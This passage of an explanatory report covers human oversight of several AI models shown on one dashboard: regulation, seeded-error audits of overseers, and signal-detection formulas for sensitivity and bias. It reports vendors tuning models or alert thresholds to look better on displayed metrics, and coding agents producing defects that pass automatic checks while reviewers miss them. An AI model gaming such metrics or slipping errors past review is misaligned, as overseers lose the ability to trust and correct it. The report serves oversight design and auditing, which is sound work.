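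Pollster ratings come closer to the two-monitor screen. FiveThirtyEight, a US polling site that ABC News closed in 2025, graded polling firms on their past accuracy and printed the grade beside each poll in its averages, which gave more weight to better-rated firms. The site gave firms with few past polls a provisional grade, such as B/C, and pulled their scores towards the average, much as the ten imaginary alerts do for monitor C.

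The pollster ratings could not protect readers from errors that most pollsters shared. In 2020, many highly rated pollsters understated support for Donald Trump, like most others. Good records for ten models would give readers a similarly false sense of security if all ten had learned from the same flawed data.

### What the law requires

The US requirement ends on December 28, 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which runs the certification programme, published its final rule on October 28. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms the dates. Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule also removes developers' duties to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to keep the source attributes up to date.

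The government argued that the requirement discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule. But many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's medical device review. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again at every update. A buyer planning a shared dashboard should also ask for each model's separate outputs, a version number on each output, notice of updates, and a period in which the old and new versions run side by side.

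The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Article 13 of the Act requires a provider's instructions to state how accurate the system is, by which measures, and what could change that accuracy. The instructions must also cover any changes the provider planned in advance, the maintenance and software updates the system needs, and, where relevant, how customers can collect and interpret its logs.

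The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply an AI system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and override its output.

Neither article mentions displays that merge several systems. Article 13 requires the accuracy figure in each system's instructions, so a company could file away the instructions for ten systems and still show its staff one unlabelled score. That would fit poorly with the purpose of Article 14, since people can't allow for a system's limits if they don't know which system produced the output. Even if the company copied every accuracy figure onto the screen, those figures would come from the providers' tests, and the systems may perform differently on the company's own cases.

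A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Cooley. A provider that lawfully sold a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Buyers of older products may therefore wait years for this information unless their contracts require it.

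European standards bodies are still working out the details. The draft in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has clauses on overload and conflict, interventions triggered by alerts, and testing for over-reliance. Public comment closed on October 7, according to DIN. A companion draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on recording events that may indicate a substantial modification and events that help customers monitor a system. Both would be directly relevant to silent updates, but the wording could still change.

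### Clutter, workload and gaming

A line of text on every alert adds clutter, and staff who already skim their alerts may skim the record too. The team could show the record only when it is poor or missing, but overseers might then assume that every alert without a line is reliable. On a long queue, it works better to group alerts by which monitors flagged them. The two-monitor screen could replace the text beside 1,171 cases with three headings, for cases flagged by both monitors, by A alone and by B alone. Each heading would include the record for its group. Some overseers will still need the training described earlier to use the figures.

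An overseer would need about 867 checks to find 80 problems on the old screen and 179 on the new one. At five minutes a check, the new screen saves about 57 hours a quarter. Labelling all 1,171 flagged cases would take about 98 hours, more than the redesign would save in the first quarter. But the team could label just A's 179 alerts, most of which staff should be checking anyway, and a random 100 of the cases that only B flagged, which would take about 23 hours. If one of those 100 turned out to be real, the plausible range for the share of real problems among B-only cases would be 0.2% to 5.4%, far enough below A's 26% to settle the order of the queue.

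Once a dashboard shows a figure, some people will try to improve it without improving the model. A vendor can raise precision by raising the alert threshold. In the earlier example, this increased monitor B's precision from 6% to 38% but halved the number of problems it caught. The detail view should therefore show sensitivity next to precision. The buyer should choose and label the sample, because a vendor could leave out the difficult cases.

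Herding is a subtler form of gaming in which polling firms adjust or withhold results that differ too much from those of other firms. FiveThirtyEight lowered the ratings of firms whose results were suspiciously close to the average. A vendor could likewise tune a model to match the others on a dashboard, which would make it look dependable but leave no reason to include it. A team can check for this by tracking how often each model disagrees with the rest and how often it is right when it does. A model that stops disagreeing after an update, without becoming more accurate, has probably become less useful to the panel.

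## Testing whether overseers can tell the models apart

After a team redesigns a dashboard, an auditor can test whether overseers use the records on it. The auditor slips outputs with known answers into the queue and compares how overseers treat each model's correct and incorrect ones.

### Seeding the queue

Security screeners are already tested with software called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EU's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS, suggests similar "simulated anomalies" for people who oversee automated decisions. In *Human review*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional check on reviewers. When models share a dashboard,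 the auditor also needs a separate result for each model.

1. For each model, choose past outputs that someone has labelled without seeing the model's answer, half of them correct and half wrong.
2. Mix them into the ordinary queue, a few per shift, and block any resulting action from reaching a patient or customer.
3. Record whether the overseer accepts each one. For an alert, accepting means acting on it. For an answer, it means using it unchanged.
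4. Tell overseers their results after the whole round.

If eight overseers each review five correct and five wrong outputs from each of three models, they will make 40 decisions about correct outputs and 40 about wrong ones per model. At five minutes per output, the round would take 20 hours of staff time.

Showing overseers equal numbers of right and wrong outputs from each model lets the auditor measure how they handle a good model's rare mistakes. But it also misrepresents the models, because each one is right half the time in the test. Instant feedback, which helps X-ray screeners, would here teach overseers that all the models are equally good. The auditor should therefore delay the results and explain the artificial mix when giving them.

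One model's mistakes may also be easier to notice than another's. In a separate practice session, the auditor can show two groups the same outputs but swap the model names and records between them. Any difference in acceptance between the groups beyond chance then comes from the names and records.

### Plotting acceptance against precision

The auditor next plots each model's measured precision on the horizontal axis and the share of its seeded outputs that overseers accepted on the vertical axis, with separate lines for correct and wrong outputs. If overseers use the records, both lines rise, because people are more willing to accept a reliable model's outputs, whether correct or wrong. If both lines are flat, overseers treat the models alike, and the dashboard either hides the difference in reliability or shows it in a form that nobody uses.

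A flat line is harmless only when the overseer can check every case perfectly, because such an overseer will accept all the correct outputs and none of the wrong ones, whichever model produced them.

A single line plotting everyday acceptance rates against model accuracy would be misleading. Suppose an overseer ignores the model's name and accepts 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. They would accept 75% of outputs from a model that is right 90% of the time and 55% from a model that is right half the time. The line rises only because the better model makes fewer mistakes to reject. Overall agreement rates have the same weakness. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed 95% of its recommendations. That figure doesn't show how many wrong recommendations police followed.

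According to Gaube and colleagues, a person can notice a problem only if the relevant cue is accessible and the person detects it. To find out why a line is flat, the auditor can ask overseers after the round to rank the models by reliability. Overseers who can't do this have not seen or understood the records. Those who rank the models correctly but accept every model's outputs at the same rate need practice in using what they know.

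### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person tells correct outputs from wrong ones, from bias, which is the person's general tendency to accept or reject outputs. An acceptance rate combines the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

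Let *H* be the share of correct outputs that an overseer accepts (correct adherence) and *F* the share of wrong outputs accepted (1 minus corrective override). The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A *d*′ of 0 means the overseer accepts wrong outputs as readily as correct ones. A negative *c* means the overseer tends to accept outputs. Here are two invented overseers whose models are right 80% of the time in everyday work.

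| | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30% | 90% |
| Sensitivity *d*′ | 1.37 | 0.36 |
| Bias *c* | −0.16 | −1.46 |
| Overall accuracy | 78% | 78% |

Of 1,000 everyday outputs, 200 are wrong. Dana catches 140 of the wrong outputs but also rejects 160 correct ones, while Omar catches 20 and rejects 40 correct ones, so both are 78% accurate.

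With few seeds, an overseer may accept all or none of them, which makes *z* infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a standard correction, which is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the total. Five acceptances out of five then become 5.5/6, or 92%.

Accuracy also hid a change in bias in a real experiment with 290 people. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked participants whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, with a *c* 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people working alone. Knowing more about the subject improved sensitivity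 but had no effect on bias, so the test should include experienced staff.

A tendency to accept isn't always a fault. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. On a dashboard with several models, the right bias therefore differs from model to model. Suppose a model is right a share *p* of the time, and accepting a wrong output is *k* times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Under the usual assumption of two normal curves with equal spread, the best bias is

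*c* = ln(*k* × (1 − *p*) / *p*) / *d*′

The next table applies this to Dana with *k* = 4. On a merged screen she can't adjust to the model, so her acceptance rates stay the same.

| Model is right | Merged screen: correct accepted | Merged screen: wrong accepted | Best bias for each model: correct accepted | Best bias for each model: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 30% | 90% | 46% |
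| 70% | 80% | 30% | 61% | 14% |
| 50% | 80% | 30% | 37% | 4% |

If each model produces 100 outputs, Dana accepts 27 wrong outputs and rejects 42 correct ones on the merged screen. With the best bias for each model, she would accept 11 wrong outputs and reject 68 correct ones. If each accepted mistake counts as four units of harm and each rejected correct output as one, the total falls from 150 to 112. If she became more cautious about all three models equally, it would fall only to 132, so about half of the improvement depends on knowing which model is which.

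Dana can tell good outputs from bad ones, but she can't tell which models are better. An auditor who calculated only her overall *d*′ would miss this, so auditors need to calculate *H*, *F* and *c* separately for each model.

### People who oversee AI agents

Asking overseers how confident they feel takes less effort than seeding a queue, but recent studies of AI agents suggest that confidence is a weak indicator of whether people catch mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement.

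Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. The fix rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, yet confidence hardly varied. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 out of 5 when participants fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for the others.

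Counting checks would not have worked either. Participants did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but their targeted checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In five of those, they didn't recognise the evidence.

In the study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. Still, an auditor who places every seed just after an incident may measure a brief increase in attention. The share of defects fixed also rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw their first-round results, though practice may explain part of that.

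*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies tested ways of displaying a trace, the record of steps an agent took. The agent browsed the web to answer questions such as how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

In the second study, people caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

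The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface built around the list. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers with the new one. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but they were more confident when they missed an error (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). They also praised its navigation, so a satisfaction survey would probably have favoured it even though they caught no more errors with it.

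Overseers may also review less carefully at work than in a laboratory. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits for agents, planned tasks with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them work. When reviewing, many treated the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof of correct code, or skimmed. Some trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about, and one felt more confident when two agents agreed.

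The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and mostly concerned small tasks, so habits may have changed. They still suggest that the auditor should include seeded mistakes that pass the tests and follow the plan, because people's usual shortcuts would easily catch any that didn't. The auditor should place these mistakes in everyday work, where people use those shortcuts.

These three studies show that people miss mistakes and still feel sure. None of them compared agents with different track records, so they don't show whether people can tell a weak agent from a strong one.

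### Counting the reviewer as part of the system

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to include people's mistakes when deciding whether to deploy an agent. Their framework, READY, comes from the AI company Scale AI. In its simplest form, the organisation accepts outputs above a confidence threshold automatically and sends the rest to a person. If *s* is the share accepted automatically, *a* the accuracy of those outputs and *h* the reviewer's success rate on the rest, then

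reliability = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

The team chooses the threshold on one set of cases and tests it on another, so that a lucky choice doesn't count as success. In a trial on 750 questions about patients' records, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, mainly because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

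The framework lets a team measure or assume *h*. In the trial, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers succeed 90% of the time with every system. They calculated that each arrangement would still pass with a success rate as low as 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. If reviewers succeeded only 70% of the time, estimated reliability would be about 75% with GPT-5.4, below the target, and 80% with Sonnet 5.

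A seeded test can replace the assumption with a measurement for each model. The seeds should resemble the cases that the model sends to review, which are usually harder than average. On yes-or-no questions, the earlier formula for a person's accuracy then gives *h*. If 60% of the outputs sent to review were correct, Dana would succeed on 76% of them, well short of 90%. On questions with more than two possible answers, a reviewer who rejects a wrong output must also find the right one. In the coding study, participants recognised four defects but failed to fix them.

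### Established practice and proposals

Seeding threats is an established practice in X-ray screening, and psychology has established formulas for sensitivity and bias. Regulators have suggested related tests for people who oversee automated decisions, but READY and the use of signal detection for AI oversight are research proposals. Balancing seeds across models, plotting acceptance against precision, and using the result to separate a model are also proposals, and none of the studies above tested them.

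The law doesn't yet settle how thoroughly an organisation must test its human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking oversight under the EU's AI Act. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that staff have had training and that a stop button exists. This takes little effort but doesn't show that anyone catches mistakes. Experiments can show that, but they need time and expertise, and their results may not apply to another workplace. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result.

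### When to repeat the test

Langer, Lazar and Baum also note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one. READY's principle for agents is to redo only the work that a change has made invalid. The table adapts this principle to overseers.

| What changed | What to redo |
|---|---|
| The estimated cost of a mistake | Recalculate the best bias from the existing results |
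| The base rate | Measure each model's precision again and redraw the chart; retest if the models' order or displayed records change |
| A model's version, settings or alert threshold | Build a new record and retest with outputs from the new version |
| The screen layout, the training or many of the staff | Retest, using new cases of similar difficulty |

Overseers can easily overlook a change in the base rate because the software stays the same. If the problem that monitor A is meant to detect became five times rarer, A's precision would fall from 45% to 14%, and overseers who kept accepting its alerts as before would trust it too much.

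Even when nothing has triggered a test, a few seeded cases each month would reveal slow changes in people's habits. Overseers should know that the organisation seeds cases but not which ones.

### When to take a model off the merged view

The team should decide how it will respond to the results before it sees them. One reasonable rule is to act if a model has clearly lower precision than the others and overseers accept its wrong outputs about as often as the best model's wrong outputs. In that case, the team shows the overseers the results, trains them and tests again. If the second test gives the same result, the team moves the model out of the merged view and gives it its own heading or a separate channel with its own reviewers.

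With 40 decisions per model, the difference between two acceptance rates has a margin of error of about 20 points, or more if each overseer's decisions resemble one another. This is enough to detect the 42-point gap between the best and worst models in Dana's table, but not a 10-point gap. The team should decide in advance how large a gap it expects, and call the line flat only if the results rule out a gap of that size.

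If *d*′ for a model is close to zero, overseers accept its right and wrong outputs about equally often, and moving it to another part of the screen won't help them. The team can instead give them more information about each case or find reviewers with the right expertise. If neither works, the organisation shouldn't count human review as a safeguard for that model, and should switch the model off wherever it isn't reliable enough to work unchecked.
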